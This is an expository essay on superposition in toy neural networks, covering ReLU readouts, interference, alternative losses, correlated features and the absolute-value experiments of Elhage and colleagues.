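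One of their examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, and the dot product between any two different features' vectors is 1/7 or −1/7. They activate six features and use a bias of −6/7, and the ReLU's output is positive for exactly those six. But handling every combination of k active features requires (2k − 1)/7 < 1, which fails from k = 4 onwards. The network can therefore handle some combinations of six features although it fails on some combinations of four. Sparse random inputs rarely contain the combinations that fail, so a loss that averages over inputs gives them little weight.

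### A filter that shrinks small signals

A ReLU removes negative signals of any size. An odd power such as t³ keeps the sign but shrinks small signals far more than large ones. A false signal of 0.3 becomes 0.027, while a true signal of 1 stays at 1. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner replaced the ReLU with an odd power, t^q. They also removed the bias and let the features take positive and negative values symmetrically. Interference of either sign is then equally likely, and a one-sided filter such as a ReLU would delete half of the true signals.

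Without superposition, the improvement over an output of all zeros is of order pm, as it is for a linear network. With superposition and very sparse features, it can reach order pmᵠ. For a cube and ten hidden dimensions, this is a hundred times as large, ignoring constant factors that the theorem does not specify. The result assumes that m is large enough and that there are more than mᵠ features.

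We can see where mᵠ comes from by placing mᵠ arrows of length one in m dimensions so that all their dot products are at most of order 1/√m. If one feature is active with value 1, the power reduces the false signal in each other output to order m^(−q/2), so its square is of order 1/mᵠ. Over mᵠ outputs, the squared errors add up to at most a constant that does not depend on m, and scaling the arrows suitably leaves a net gain for every feature. The network cannot do better than order mᵠ, because (wᵢ·h)ᵠ is a weighted sum of products of q hidden values and there are only mᵠ such products, so the readout effectively has mᵠ dimensions.

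These bounds match when p is below about 1/mᵠ. For denser features, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove that the best improvement is at least of order mp^(1/q) and, for well-behaved distributions of the feature values, at most of order m. They do not know where in that range it lies. In simulations with a cube, 6,000 features and 10 or 15 dimensions, the improvement was proportional to p for very sparse features, as the theorem predicts, but the results for denser features were ambiguous. They also doubt that gradient descent finds anything like the highly structured arrangement in their proof, so a trained network may achieve less than the theorem shows is possible with this filter.

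### How many features a trained network represents

A trained ReLU autoencoder represents only some of its features if it is narrow, and all of them if it is wide enough. The main experiment in *Emergent phases of superposition* has 10,000 features, with an average of 50 active at once. In narrow networks, some features have arrows of about length 1 and the rest have arrows of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups. As the width m grows, more features have arrows of about length 1, until all of them do.

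Leaving a feature out produces an error that doesn't depend on the network's width m, while representing it produces interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the network gets wider. If there are n features and k are active on average, the two errors are of similar size when m is of order k log(n/k). For 10,000 features and k = 50, this is about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor. Well below this width, the loss is roughly proportional to k and barely depends on m. Well above it, the loss grows roughly as k²/m.

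The critical width has nearly the same form as the condition Ivanitskiy and colleagues give for random combinations, that m must be well above k log n. It also matches the classical number of measurements that compressed sensing needs to recover a sparse vector. Training thus tends to include every feature at about the width where a simple threshold can separate active features from inactive ones.

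*Emergent phases of superposition* also calculates how strong the filter should be. In a wide network with sparse features, the best bias is negative, with a size of about √(2 log(n/k)) times the standard deviation of the interference. With one feature in 200 active, this is 3.3 standard deviations, so very little interference gets through to the outputs of inactive features. Most of the remaining error is in the active features. The bias distorts their values, and the ReLU passes on their interference because their total signal is positive. The calculation treats interference as Gaussian noise, which overestimates how often it gets past the ReLU.

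When some features are active more often than others, the frequent ones receive less interference and have biases closer to zero. The loss is lower than it would be if all features were equally frequent and the same number were active on average, but the network has to be wider before it represents the rarest features.

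## Does the ReLU readout assume what it should show?

A ReLU readout does not force a network into superposition. On dense data, the ReLU output model of Elhage and colleagues learned the same solution as the linear model.

Still, the design may make superposition look easier or more useful than it would be in a real network. The readout gives every feature its own ReLU, although the bottleneck is too narrow to give every feature its own dimension. The network only reconstructs its input, so it never uses the features it has stored. Because the loss is an average, errors on rare combinations of features barely raise it.

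### One ReLU for every feature

In the experiments on geometry, the toy network compresses 400 features into 30 hidden dimensions and reconstructs them with 400 ReLUs. A layer with 400 neurons could give each feature its own neuron and would not need superposition. The toy network therefore removes interference in a layer with as many neurons as features, which a network that is narrow throughout does not have.

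Elhage and colleagues defend the ReLU readout by arguing that features in a real network pass through an activation function whenever the network computes with them. This fits transformers, the networks behind current language models, fairly well. A transformer passes information from layer to layer in a vector called the residual stream, and layers of neurons read from it. Elhage and colleagues suggest the residual stream as one analogue of their bottleneck, so the neurons that read from it would correspond to the readout. In many transformers these layers are about four times as wide as the stream, which happens to match the ratio of twenty features to five dimensions in the basic experiment. But researchers invoke superposition to explain how a model could have far more features than neurons, and in that case there are too few neurons to filter each feature separately.

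Elhage and colleagues also describe the output layer differently in the 2022 paper. They treat the input vector as the activity of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron, and the output as an estimate of that activity. The ReLUs that remove the interference then belong to the imagined network, so the small network that a researcher would observe still needs some way to remove the interference.

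The objection is less serious for two reasons. First, a layer only has to filter the features it uses. If a stream with 100 dimensions stores 1,000 features, ten successive layers of 100 neurons could each read a different 100 of them, and every feature would get its own ReLU without any layer being wider than the stream. Second, the readout is weak, so the toy model's success does not come from a powerful decoder. Elhage and colleagues point out that the readout consists of one linear map and one nonlinearity, whereas a recovery algorithm in compressed sensing can use any computation.

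However, a neuron that combines several features cannot filter each one before combining them. Whether this is a problem depends on how accurately a linear function can read the features.

### Three ways to read a feature

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a layer can represent features linearly. Each feature is boolean, either present (1) or absent (0). Let a be the layer's activation vector and r a vector of readout weights. The readout may also include a constant.

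- A feature is **linearly separable** if, for some r, the readout r·a is always higher when the feature is present than when it is absent. The gap between the two cases can be as small as one likes.
- Features have an **ε-linear representation** if each has a readout r·a that differs from the feature's true value by less than ε on every allowed input.
- Features have a **ReLU-linear representation** if the readouts ReLU(r·a), one for each feature, have an error below ε on average. The error on one input is the length of the vector of errors across all features.

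The toy autoencoders are meant to satisfy the last of these. An antipodal pair shows how much the definitions differ. Let the features again be boolean and stored as h = x₁ − x₂, with at most one active at a time. The ReLU readout of the first feature is max(0, h). The affine readout (a linear function plus a constant) with the smallest maximum error is h/2 + 1/4.

| Input | h | Correct output for feature 1 | ReLU readout | Best affine readout |
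|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Neither active | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Feature 2 active | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |

The ReLU readout is exact, while the affine readout is off by 1/4 every time, which is the smallest worst-case error any affine readout can have. An affine readout's value at h = 0 is midway between its values at −1 and 1. The correct outputs at −1 and 1 are 0 and 1, whose midpoint is 1/2, but the correct output at h = 0 is 0. Because of this difference of 1/2, the errors at the three points can't all be smaller than 1/4. For a pentagon with at most one active feature, the same reasoning gives a worst-case error of about 0.31, while a ReLU readout with a suitable bias is again exact.

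The antipodal pair is therefore linearly separable and has a ReLU-linear representation with no error, but it has an ε-linear representation only if ε is greater than 1/4.

The size of ε matters when a later layer combines features. Suppose a layer represents two features with errors below ε, and the next layer must compute whether both are present. A single neuron can add the two readouts, subtract 1 and apply a ReLU. With perfect readouts, the result is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. With imperfect ones, the sum is off by less than 2ε, and a ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the output is also off by less than 2ε. For "at least one is present", the next layer can use 1 − ReLU(1 − sum), with the same error bound. Later layers can use these results in the same way as the original features, but in this simple scheme the error bound doubles with every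 layer, so a deep network also has to reduce these errors along the way.

Features stored in antipodal pairs are harder to combine. Suppose two dimensions store four features as h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₃ − x₄, with at most one feature active in each pair. The 2022 readout recovers all four features exactly, but three inputs are enough to show that a single neuron in the next layer cannot detect whether either feature 1 or feature 3 is present.

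| Active features | (h₁, h₂) | Is feature 1 or feature 3 present? | Sum of the two affine readouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | (1, −1) | Yes | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 1) | Yes | 1/2 |
| None | (0, 0) | No | 1/2 |

The empty input lies exactly midway between the other two, so the neuron's weighted sum for it is midway between its sums for the others, whatever its weights. The neuron's output therefore cannot be higher for both of the other two inputs than for the empty input. The two affine readouts are each off by 1/4, and together these errors are just large enough that the answer can't be recovered from the readouts.

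An arrangement with no reconstruction error can still be awkward for the next layer to use. If a neuron adds up features directly from the bottleneck, negative interference from one feature can cancel the true signal of another. Two neurons solve this problem. One computes ReLU(h₁) and the other computes ReLU(h₂), which removes the negative interference before the network adds the results.

All four features in this example are linearly separable, and the readouts of features 1 and 3 use perpendicular directions. Hänni and colleagues report the stronger result that some linearly separable features have combinations that remain inseparable even after a further layer of neurons, because the gap between "present" and "absent" can be arbitrarily small. For two features, this requires infinitely many possible inputs. With finitely many, there is always some gap, and two neurons are enough in principle.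 But turning a tiny gap into a clear signal takes very large weights, which also amplify any noise.

The objection about one ReLU per feature is therefore right about computation, because the toy model does not show that a narrow layer can combine all of its stored features at once. But the model does show that the layer can store them for later neurons to read individually. For that purpose, ε-linear representation seems too strict, since it excludes an antipodal pair that a single ReLU per feature reads perfectly. Hänni and colleagues say that future evidence could call for a different definition.

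Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, later considered a similar requirement. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he suggested that a linear representation might also have to be "almost linearly readable", so that a linear function can retrieve a feature's strength up to some noise. He thought this follows from the other properties of a linear representation when features are well separated. The two features of an antipodal pair are not well separated in this sense, because they lie along the same line. Olah was unsure how to formalise the idea and whether it belonged in the definition.

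### Copying without computing

The toy model's correct output is its input. If the bottleneck were as wide as the input, the network could copy every feature perfectly, and the final ReLU would change nothing because the features are never negative. The ReLU only corrects errors that the bottleneck causes. This fits poorly with the argument for including it, because the network ends before it computes anything with its features.

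It also weakens the case for describing the hidden layer in terms of features. An antipodal pair stores a single number between −1 and 1, which could be described as two features or as one signed quantity, like a temperature above or below freezing. In a toy model, we can count two features because the data has two independent coordinates. In a real network, the better reason to count two would be that later layers treat them differently, and a network that only copies its input can't provide evidence of that.

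On the other hand, Elhage and colleagues were asking the narrower question of whether a neural network can represent more features than it has neurons. They wrote that if it cannot, the superposition hypothesis "may be comfortably dismissed". Copying tests this directly, because a network that can reproduce a feature must have stored it in some form. The result was also not guaranteed. Compressed sensing had shown that a suitable decoder can recover sparse vectors from few dimensions, but not that gradient descent would find an arrangement that works with such a simple readout.

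The objection doesn't undermine this demonstration, only the further inference that a network which has to use its features would store them in the same way. To support that inference, *Toy Models of Superposition* also trains a network to output absolute values. It criticises its own attempt to put a ReLU in the hidden layer of a copying network, because the trained network bypassed the ReLU wherever possible.

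### Failures on rare combinations

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the two features of an antipodal pair cancel when both are active. If the features are boolean and each is independently active 1% of the time, both are active on one input in 10,000, and the error vector for that input has length √2. The average error over all inputs is about 0.00014, so the pair has a ReLU-linear representation for any ε above that. Yet the features are not even linearly separable, because h is 0 both when neither is active and when both are.

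Any one pair rarely cancels, but in a layer with 10,000 independent pairs of this kind, at least one pair cancels on 63% of inputs. About 200 features are active on each input, and on average two of them are lost. This might not matter if a later layer adds up weak evidence from many features, but it would matter in a long calculation that needs every intermediate result to be right.

These numbers are for independent features. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on groups of features that tend to be active together. If there was room, the networks gave the features within a group perpendicular or nearly perpendicular directions, so that they did not interfere. Features that never occurred together were more likely to share a dimension, where possible with negative interference. The average loss can therefore be quite a good guide to which combinations of features matter, as long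 as the network is later used on the same kind of data.

The loss on ordinary data is a poor guide to how a network handles unusual inputs. Elhage and colleagues also measured the damage from deliberately harmful changes to the input, no larger than a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes, and the vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. The loss did not reveal this, since the same training that lowered it had produced the interference.

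Some evidence suggests that interference also affects the outputs of real networks. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Olah, Turner and Conerly discuss interference weights, which are connections between features that exist only because the network stores its weights in superposition. They consider these weights a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general, rather than on one example at a time. A follow-up note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread identifies such a weight in a trained transformer. It links "IN" to a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so it increases the loss whenever it affects the output. This error differs from two active features cancelling each other, but it does show that a trained network does not necessarily filter out all interference.

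Requiring accuracy on every input would rule out superposition altogether. If boolean features outnumber dimensions and every combination can occur, then for at least one feature, every affine readout has a worst-case error of at least 1/2, which is no better than always answering 1/2. The synthetic data of 2022 allow every combination, although most are extremely unlikely. Hänni and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting how many features can be active at once, and their theorem about deep circuits makes an exception for a negligible fraction of inputs. So the critics of averaging also accept some rare failures, but they object to a loss that doesn't show whether the readouts on the remaining inputs are accurate enough to compute with.

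### Is squared error too lenient or too strict?

Squared error can also be too strict, because it adds up many small errors that a later layer could ignore. The arrangement that Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with dot products of 1/7 or −1/7. If one feature is active with value 1 and the readout is linear, that feature reads as 1 and the other 49 read as 1/7 or −1/7.

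| Output | Squared error | Largest single error | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the active feature, ±1/7 for the others | 49 × (1/7)² = 1 | 1/7 | 49 × (1/7)⁴ ≈ 0.02 |
| 0 for every feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two outputs have the same squared error, even though the first makes it easy to tell which feature is active and the second, which is all zeros, gives no information. With twice as many features and false signals of the same size, the all-zero output would have the lower squared error.

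Elhage and colleagues note in an aside that, for a linear model, squared error penalises the sum of the squared dot products, whereas work on compressed sensing often uses the largest dot product. A linear autoencoder gains nothing from superposition under squared error, but it can gain a lot when judged by its largest error. As long as only one feature is active at a time, the 50 features above have an ε-linear representation for any ε greater than 1/7, without a ReLU. The conclusion that superposition needs a nonlinear readout therefore depends partly on the choice of loss.

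Squared error is practical because it is smooth, so one can train a network with it by gradient descent. A loss that is 0 if every error is below ε and 1 otherwise is flat almost everywhere, which leaves gradient descent no direction to follow. Squared error is also a natural choice if one treats the errors as Gaussian noise. It does not depend on the choice of axes, but this is hardly an advantage here, since the feature axes are the ones that matter.

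Trainability is a good reason not to use a pass-or-fail criterion, but it doesn't require squared error. The fourth power of the error is just as smooth, and under it the informative output in the example scores about fifty times better than the empty one.

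## Can superposition arise without a ReLU readout?

Superposition can arise without a ReLU readout, although it is not always the kind that the 2022 model shows. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner replaced the ReLU with an odd power applied to each output, but their readout is still nonlinear. A network that is linear from input to output gains nothing from superposition when the features are independent and the loss is squared error on every output, so the loss or the data has to change. Researchers have tried leaving inactive features out of the loss, replacing squared error, and training on correlated features.

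### Scoring only the active feature

Zephaniah Roe and Rick Goldstein trained a network with 100 features, two hidden dimensions and no ReLU. Each input has one randomly chosen target feature, with a value between 0 and 1. Every other feature is present with probability p, with a value between 0 and 0.1. The loss is the squared error on the target's output alone, so the other 99 outputs don't affect it.

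At p = 0.95, about 94 other features are weakly active on each input. To test the trained network, Roe and Goldstein activated one feature at a time and checked whether its output was the highest of the 100. In the example they show, 31 features passed. At p = 0, they found it fairly easy to get more than 50 to pass. An ordinary linear autoencoder with two dimensions can store only two independent features completely.

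The formula for the average loss shows where the gain comes from. With the best bias, it is

L = (1/100) [ (1/12) Σₜ (1 − ‖wₜ‖²)² + v Σₜ Σⱼ≠ₜ (wₜ·wⱼ)² ]

where 1/12 is the variance of a target feature and v, about 0.0009 at p = 0.95, is the variance of a weakly active one. The two sums are again the feature benefit and the interference. In the ordinary linear autoencoder they have equal weight, but here interference counts about 90 times less. Storing two features perfectly and dropping the other 98 gives a loss of about 0.082. Spreading 100 arrows evenly around a circle, with a squared length of 0.65, gives about 0.029. Overlapping directions now really do lower the loss of a linear network.

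However, the loss does not reward the network for telling features apart. At p = 0, the loss would be zero even if all 100 arrows were the same vector of length one, because the hidden layer would hold only the target's value and every output would repeat it. Plain gradient descent at p = 0 would not turn the arrows, because each step only lengthens or shortens the target's arrow, so the features that pass the test there could have separate directions only because of the random initial weights. At p = 0.95, the loss is somewhat lower when the arrows spread out, but placing 50 identical arrows on each of two perpendicular axes gives exactly the same loss as spacing all 100 evenly around a circle.

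The test is also easier than the training data. Neighbouring arrows on the even circle are 3.6° apart, so when one feature is active alone, its output is 1 and its neighbours' outputs are 0.998. That gap is enough to pass, but a neighbour's arrow only has to be 0.2% longer to cause a mistake. Roe and Goldstein report that mistakes come from slightly longer neighbours. On the training inputs, the weakly active features typically push the hidden vector about 12° sideways even when the target is at full strength, so the vector's two coordinates aren't enough to reliably identify which of the 100 features is the target.

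Readers of the experiment objected on similar grounds. One said that restricting the loss to the target felt like cheating. Another, who had tried similar losses at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said that ignoring inactive features always made the task unrealistically easy. This commenter argued that a network has to read features off with little interference as well as store them. Roe and Goldstein replied that real models might have an effective way to handle a lot of interference, but they conceded that the experiment works only because the loss selects the target. They had already written that this selection "serves as a covert non-linearity". They also said they were not confident in the work, which consisted of about 30 hours of experiments.

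The objection seems right. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) give a lower limit of (n − m)/(m(n − 1)) on the average squared false signal for any linear readout that reads each of n features at full strength from m dimensions. For 100 features in two dimensions this is 0.49, so a typical false signal is about 0.7 when the true one is 1. A real network might ignore the other 99 outputs if another part of it identified the relevant feature, for instance from the rest of a text, but the two-dimensional layer would then supply only that feature's approximate value.

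Roe and Goldstein were motivated partly by cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which also uses only the probability that the network gives to the correct class. But that probability depends on all the outputs, so a high false signal does raise the cross-entropy loss.

### Replacing squared error

Linda and Phil tested cross-entropy and other losses on linear autoencoders with two hidden dimensions and no bias. Linda had run into trouble with squared error in earlier experiments, where she trained a network to hold more small circuits than it had neurons. She added noise to the input and expected a compromise between limiting the noise and keeping the circuits distinguishable, but the network used almost as few neurons per circuit as it could.

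For the comparison, they trained networks on three, four and five features with exactly one active, and on five features with exactly two active. They ran each setting five times with each of four losses:

- **Squared error** and **L⁴ loss** average the second and fourth powers of the output errors.
- **Binary cross-entropy** converts each output separately into a probability that its feature is active, and penalises a low probability for the correct answer.
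- **Cross-entropy** converts all the outputs together into probabilities that add up to 1, and penalises a low probability for the active feature. It therefore applies only when exactly one feature is active.

The table gives the penalty for a false signal of 0.5 in either direction, and the results with one active feature.

| Loss | Penalty for +0.5 | Penalty for −0.5 | What the trained networks did |
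|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0.25 | No clear pattern, and some features nearly coincided |
| L⁴ | 0.06 | 0.06 | Features avoided both similar and opposite directions |
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.97 | 0.47 | Superposition with three features; with four or five, two nearly perpendicular features and the rest dropped |
| Cross-entropy | Depends on the other outputs | Depends on the other outputs | The clearest superposition |

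With two active features, none of the losses gave a tidy arrangement.

The triangle of three features in two dimensions shows why L⁴ loss makes a difference. At the triangle's best scale, the active feature reads as 2/3 and the other two as −1/3, so all three outputs are wrong by 1/3. A network that drops one feature instead has an error of 1 on a third of the inputs. The two arrangements have the same average squared error, but the average L⁴ loss is 3 × (1/3)⁴, or 1/27, for the triangle and 1/3 for the network that drops a feature. The triangle's loss is nine times lower because L⁴ penalises one large error more than several small ones.

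L⁴ only breaks the tie between arrangements here. It does not help the linear readout recover more of each feature, because the best triangle has the same weights under both losses, up to scaling between the encoder and the readout.

With four features, L⁴ loss also favours a different arrangement from the ReLU model's antipodal pairs. The lowest L⁴ error per input, summed over the outputs, is 0.125 for two antipodal pairs and about 0.087 for four arrows whose lines are 45° apart. The antipodal pairs do worse because, without a ReLU, a false signal of −1 is as bad as one of +1.

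Linda and Phil suggest that binary cross-entropy led networks to drop features because it penalises positive interference heavily. The missing bias probably matters too. The loss approaches zero only if the readout makes the active feature's output strongly positive and every other output strongly negative. Three arrows in a triangle allow this, but without a bias, no arrangement of four or more arrows in a plane can do it for every feature. With a suitable negative bias, any number of arrows on a circle could do it. Cross-entropy needs no bias, since the active feature's output only has to exceed the others. Both results still depend on only one feature being active at a time.

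Linda and Phil also treat the ReLU of the 2022 model as part of its loss. Nothing comes between that ReLU and the loss, so training a linear autoencoder with a one-sided error produces the same weights. If z is the output before the ReLU, an inactive feature adds z² to the loss when z is positive and nothing when z is negative. Linda and Phil suggest that Elhage and colleagues chose this loss because plain squared error didn't work, although the 2022 paper justifies the ReLU by how real networks use their features.

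Whether the ReLU counts as part of the network or part of the loss affects what we can claim about the network's outputs. The outputs are clean estimates if the network includes the ReLU. If the ReLU is instead part of the loss, they contain large negative errors that the experimenter has chosen to ignore. Ignoring them is harmless only if the next layer filters each feature separately before combining the features.

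Two dimensions are too few to judge how useful a linear readout can be. The limit from Borobia and colleagues falls as the layer gets wider. With far more features than dimensions, a typical false signal can be about 1/√m in m dimensions, or 0.1 for 100 dimensions. They also trained 400 small networks with different losses, widths and sparsities. Under squared error, the learned directions had at least 18 times the minimum average squared interference, even with the best linear readout for those directions. Under L⁴ loss, the interference was within 0.02% of the minimum. Random directions come about as close, so the L⁴ result does not show that training found a clever arrangement, but the directions learned under squared error were much worse for linear readout than random ones. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that the choice of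 loss also matters in a network that computes new values.

### Training on correlated features

A linear readout can also benefit from superposition under ordinary squared error if the features are correlated. Interference then carries information about the feature it affects, which it doesn't when features are independent, so it can supply part of the correct output.

For example, five features could be the coordinates of a point in a plane along five directions 72° apart. If the point lies one unit along the first direction, the features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A model can store them as a pentagon of vectors, each with a squared length of 2/5. The first feature then contributes 0.4 to its own output, and interference from the other four adds the remaining 0.6. The same readout recovers every feature wherever the point lies. If the features were independent, these weights would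 recover only two fifths of each feature's variance.

Prieto and colleagues show that this holds whenever the data vary in at most m directions. In an optimal linear autoencoder, the interference in feature i's output is then (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ, the part of its own signal that the readout misses. They call superposition linear when features have overlapping directions but a linear decoder can still recover them to a chosen accuracy, and nonlinear when only a nonlinear decoder can.

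They first trained autoencoders on twelve binary features representing the months of the year. For each input, they picked a position on the calendar and made nearby months more likely to be active, so January often appeared with December and rarely with July. The linear autoencoder projected the features onto the data's leading principal components, which arranged them in a circle. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder learned the same circular structure. From six to ten dimensions, it formed antipodal pairs instead and used the ReLU to remove interference. Six dimensions are just enough to give each of the six pairs its own axis. At twelve dimensions, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

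Elhage and colleagues had also trained on correlated features in 2022, but reached a different conclusion. In one experiment, they used three pairs of features whose members were always active together but had unrelated values. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon with each pair side by side. As they became denser, each pair collapsed onto its principal component, making its two features indistinguishable. Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies that trade off with each other. Prieto and colleagues instead count PCA as superposition when it preserves the individual features. Much of the disagreement comes from the difference in data, because two features with unrelated values cannot both be recovered from one number, whereas the five coordinates of a point in a plane can all be recovered from two.

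Prieto and colleagues tested more realistic correlations using text from Wikipedia. They chose 10,000 frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained the 2022 ReLU autoencoder to reproduce these lists of zeros and ones. When the hidden layer had 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, as did the months' correlations in the text. A separately trained linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were perpendicular.

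Interference can help even when the network needs its ReLU. When "Beatles" is the only active word, the network barely reconstructs it. On real text, though, the R² for "Beatles" and for the band members' surnames is above 0.5, because related words raise their outputs. The related words improve the reconstruction in 81% of the test samples that contain "Beatles". When related words appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU prevent a false positive.

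Besides correlation, a narrow bottleneck and weight decay encourage this solution. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights. To store features separately and filter out the interference, a network needs an arrow of length about 1 for each feature, so the sum is roughly the number of features it represents. A projection onto m dimensions has a sum of only m. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sums are roughly 10,000 for separate storage and 200 for the projection, but the projection is accurate only if the data vary almost entirely along 200 directions. In the experiments, words with related meanings formed distinct clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. Prieto and colleagues do not yet have a complete theory of when each mechanism dominates.

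The text experiments are weaker evidence than the pentagon that a linear readout can recover more features than there are dimensions. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues classed the 522 most frequent words as linearly superposed and 4,073 others as nonlinearly superposed, using an accuracy threshold of 0.5. Since 522 is less than 800, each of these words could have had its own direction, perpendicular to the others. Their definition of superposition requires only that each feature overlap with at least one other, by any amount. The counts also suggest that most of the words the network represents well still depend on a nonlinear readout.

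A meaningful arrangement does not guarantee accurate recovery either, since words with an R² below 0.3 still clustered by topic. Circles can also appear without any correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, and its number embeddings formed circles because it used sines and cosines to add. A circle in a real network might therefore reflect how words occur together or what the network computes with them.

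### Is it the same superposition?

Each approach drops a different assumption behind the result about linear autoencoders. Roe and Goldstein ignore errors on inactive outputs, Linda and Phil do not use squared error, and Prieto and colleagues allow correlated features. All three approaches produce more feature directions than dimensions, or at least overlapping directions, but they differ greatly in what a readout can recover from those directions.

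At p = 0.95, Roe and Goldstein's network estimates a feature's value only if the feature to read is specified separately. It therefore doesn't meet the definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues adopt from Prieto and colleagues, which requires a single decoder to recover every feature to a stated accuracy. The L⁴ triangle's own readout, which has no bias, also fails if the required accuracy is high, because it recovers only half of each feature's variance. Adding a bias of 1/3 to each output would make the recovery exact, but only because exactly one of the three features is always active. Even without the bias, the outputs alone identify the active feature, because its output is 2/3 and the others are −1/3. Borobia and colleagues make the same distinction in general, noting that with more features than dimensions, a linear readout can't reproduce all sparse combinations of features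 exactly, but a threshold on its outputs can still recover exactly which features are active.

Correlated features can meet the stricter definition with a linear readout alone, because fewer numbers than features are enough to determine them all. In the pentagon example, two numbers determine all five features. This compression is useful and probably common in text, but it does not show how a network could store many unrelated sparse features. For those, a linear readout in a wide layer can keep each false signal small, but accurate values still require a nonlinear step to remove the remaining interference. A claim that features are in superposition is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the decoder, the distribution of the features and the permitted error. Shi and colleagues hold all three fixed when they count how many features a layer stores per dimension.

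## What changed when the network had to compute absolute values?

The hidden layer of the 2022 autoencoder is linear, so one can rotate it together with the weights without changing the outputs. Elhage and colleagues also wanted to study layers whose neurons have their own activation function, as in image classifiers and parts of transformers. Rotating such a layer does change the outputs, which gives features a reason to line up with individual neurons. Their first attempt kept the copying task and added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

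h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

### Copying does not need a hidden ReLU

Elhage and colleagues gave this network ten features, five neurons and importance 0.75ⁱ for feature i. Such small networks were hard to train, so for each feature density they trained 1,000 and examined the one with the lowest loss. At densities above about 0.5, each neuron represented a single feature. Between about 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features kept their own neurons and the next three shared the other two. At 0.04 and below, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. Marius Hobbhahn repeated these experiments and got the same results.

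The hidden ReLU is of no use here because copying is a linear task, and a ReLU in the middle only restricts what the layer can hold. For example, three features in two neurons can have the weights (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), apart from scale. If the hidden layer were linear, activating the second feature would give the neurons the values (1, −1), and the first feature would correctly read as 1 − 1 = 0. The hidden ReLU changes those values to (1, 0), so the same readout gives a false signal of 1, which the output bias has to cancel.

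Training therefore got around the ReLU wherever it could. Suppose the hidden layer has a bias c, and that c is large enough to keep every neuron above zero on every input. The hidden ReLU then changes nothing, and the output is

ReLU(Wᵀ(Wx + c) + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + (Wᵀc + b))

This is the earlier autoencoder with a different output bias. Elhage and colleagues found that networks with a hidden bias did learn to make all the biases positive. Removing the bias didn't solve the problem, because a network with enough features could imitate a bias by averaging over many features. For example, if 400 features are each active half the time with values between 0 and 1, their sum is about 100 on every input, give or take 6 or 7, so the network can use it as a constant. The team called this "a significant mark against studying this toy model" and looked for a task that needs the hidden ReLU.

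### Two neurons for each absolute value

They chose the absolute value. Each feature is still zero with probability S, but otherwise it is now uniform between −1 and 1, and the network has to output |xᵢ| for every feature. The network is

h = ReLU(W₁x), y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

The input weights W₁ and output weights W₂ are separate, whereas the autoencoder used one matrix for both. The loss is still the squared error, weighted by importance.

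Positive hidden biases would not help on this task. If they kept the hidden neurons in their linear range, each output would be a ReLU of a weighted sum, which can only rise or only fall as xᵢ increases, so it could not match the absolute value, which falls and then rises. Such a network could compute ReLU(xᵢ), which is correct for positive xᵢ but is 0 for every negative xᵢ.

With a hidden ReLU there is an exact solution:

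|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

To compute the absolute value of x, one neuron handles the positive side, another handles the negative side, and the output adds them. A single neuron is not enough for an isolated feature, because it is 0 on one side of x = 0 and no output weight can recover the values on that side. To check that training finds the exact solution when there are enough neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with three features and six neurons. It learned one positive-side and one negative-side neuron for each feature.

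### A hundred features in forty neurons

The main experiment has 100 features and 40 neurons, and feature i has importance 0.8ⁱ. Computing one absolute value exactly takes two neurons, so the layer can compute only 20 exactly. A network that does useful work on more than 20 features, for both positive and negative inputs, must therefore share neurons among them. The team chose these sizes because they are easy to display, and noted that the task is easier to learn with more neurons.

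| Density (1 − S) | Average number of active features | What the neurons represented |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.3 | 100 and 30 | One feature each |
| 0.1 | 10 | One feature each, apart from a few slightly mixed neurons |
| 0.03 | 3 | A few highly mixed neurons for features of low importance |
| 0.01 and 0.003 | 1 and 0.3 | More mixed neurons, each with more features |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | Every neuron highly mixed |

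Sparsity thus has much the same effect as in the autoencoder, although the network now has to transform its features. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay pure while others in the same layer became mixed. Many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary features. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its primary feature, and its weaker ones come from a mixture. Elhage and colleagues noted that earlier work had found this pattern in language models, where many neurons seem to have a clear meaning until one looks at their weaker activations, but they called the resemblance "only suggestive".

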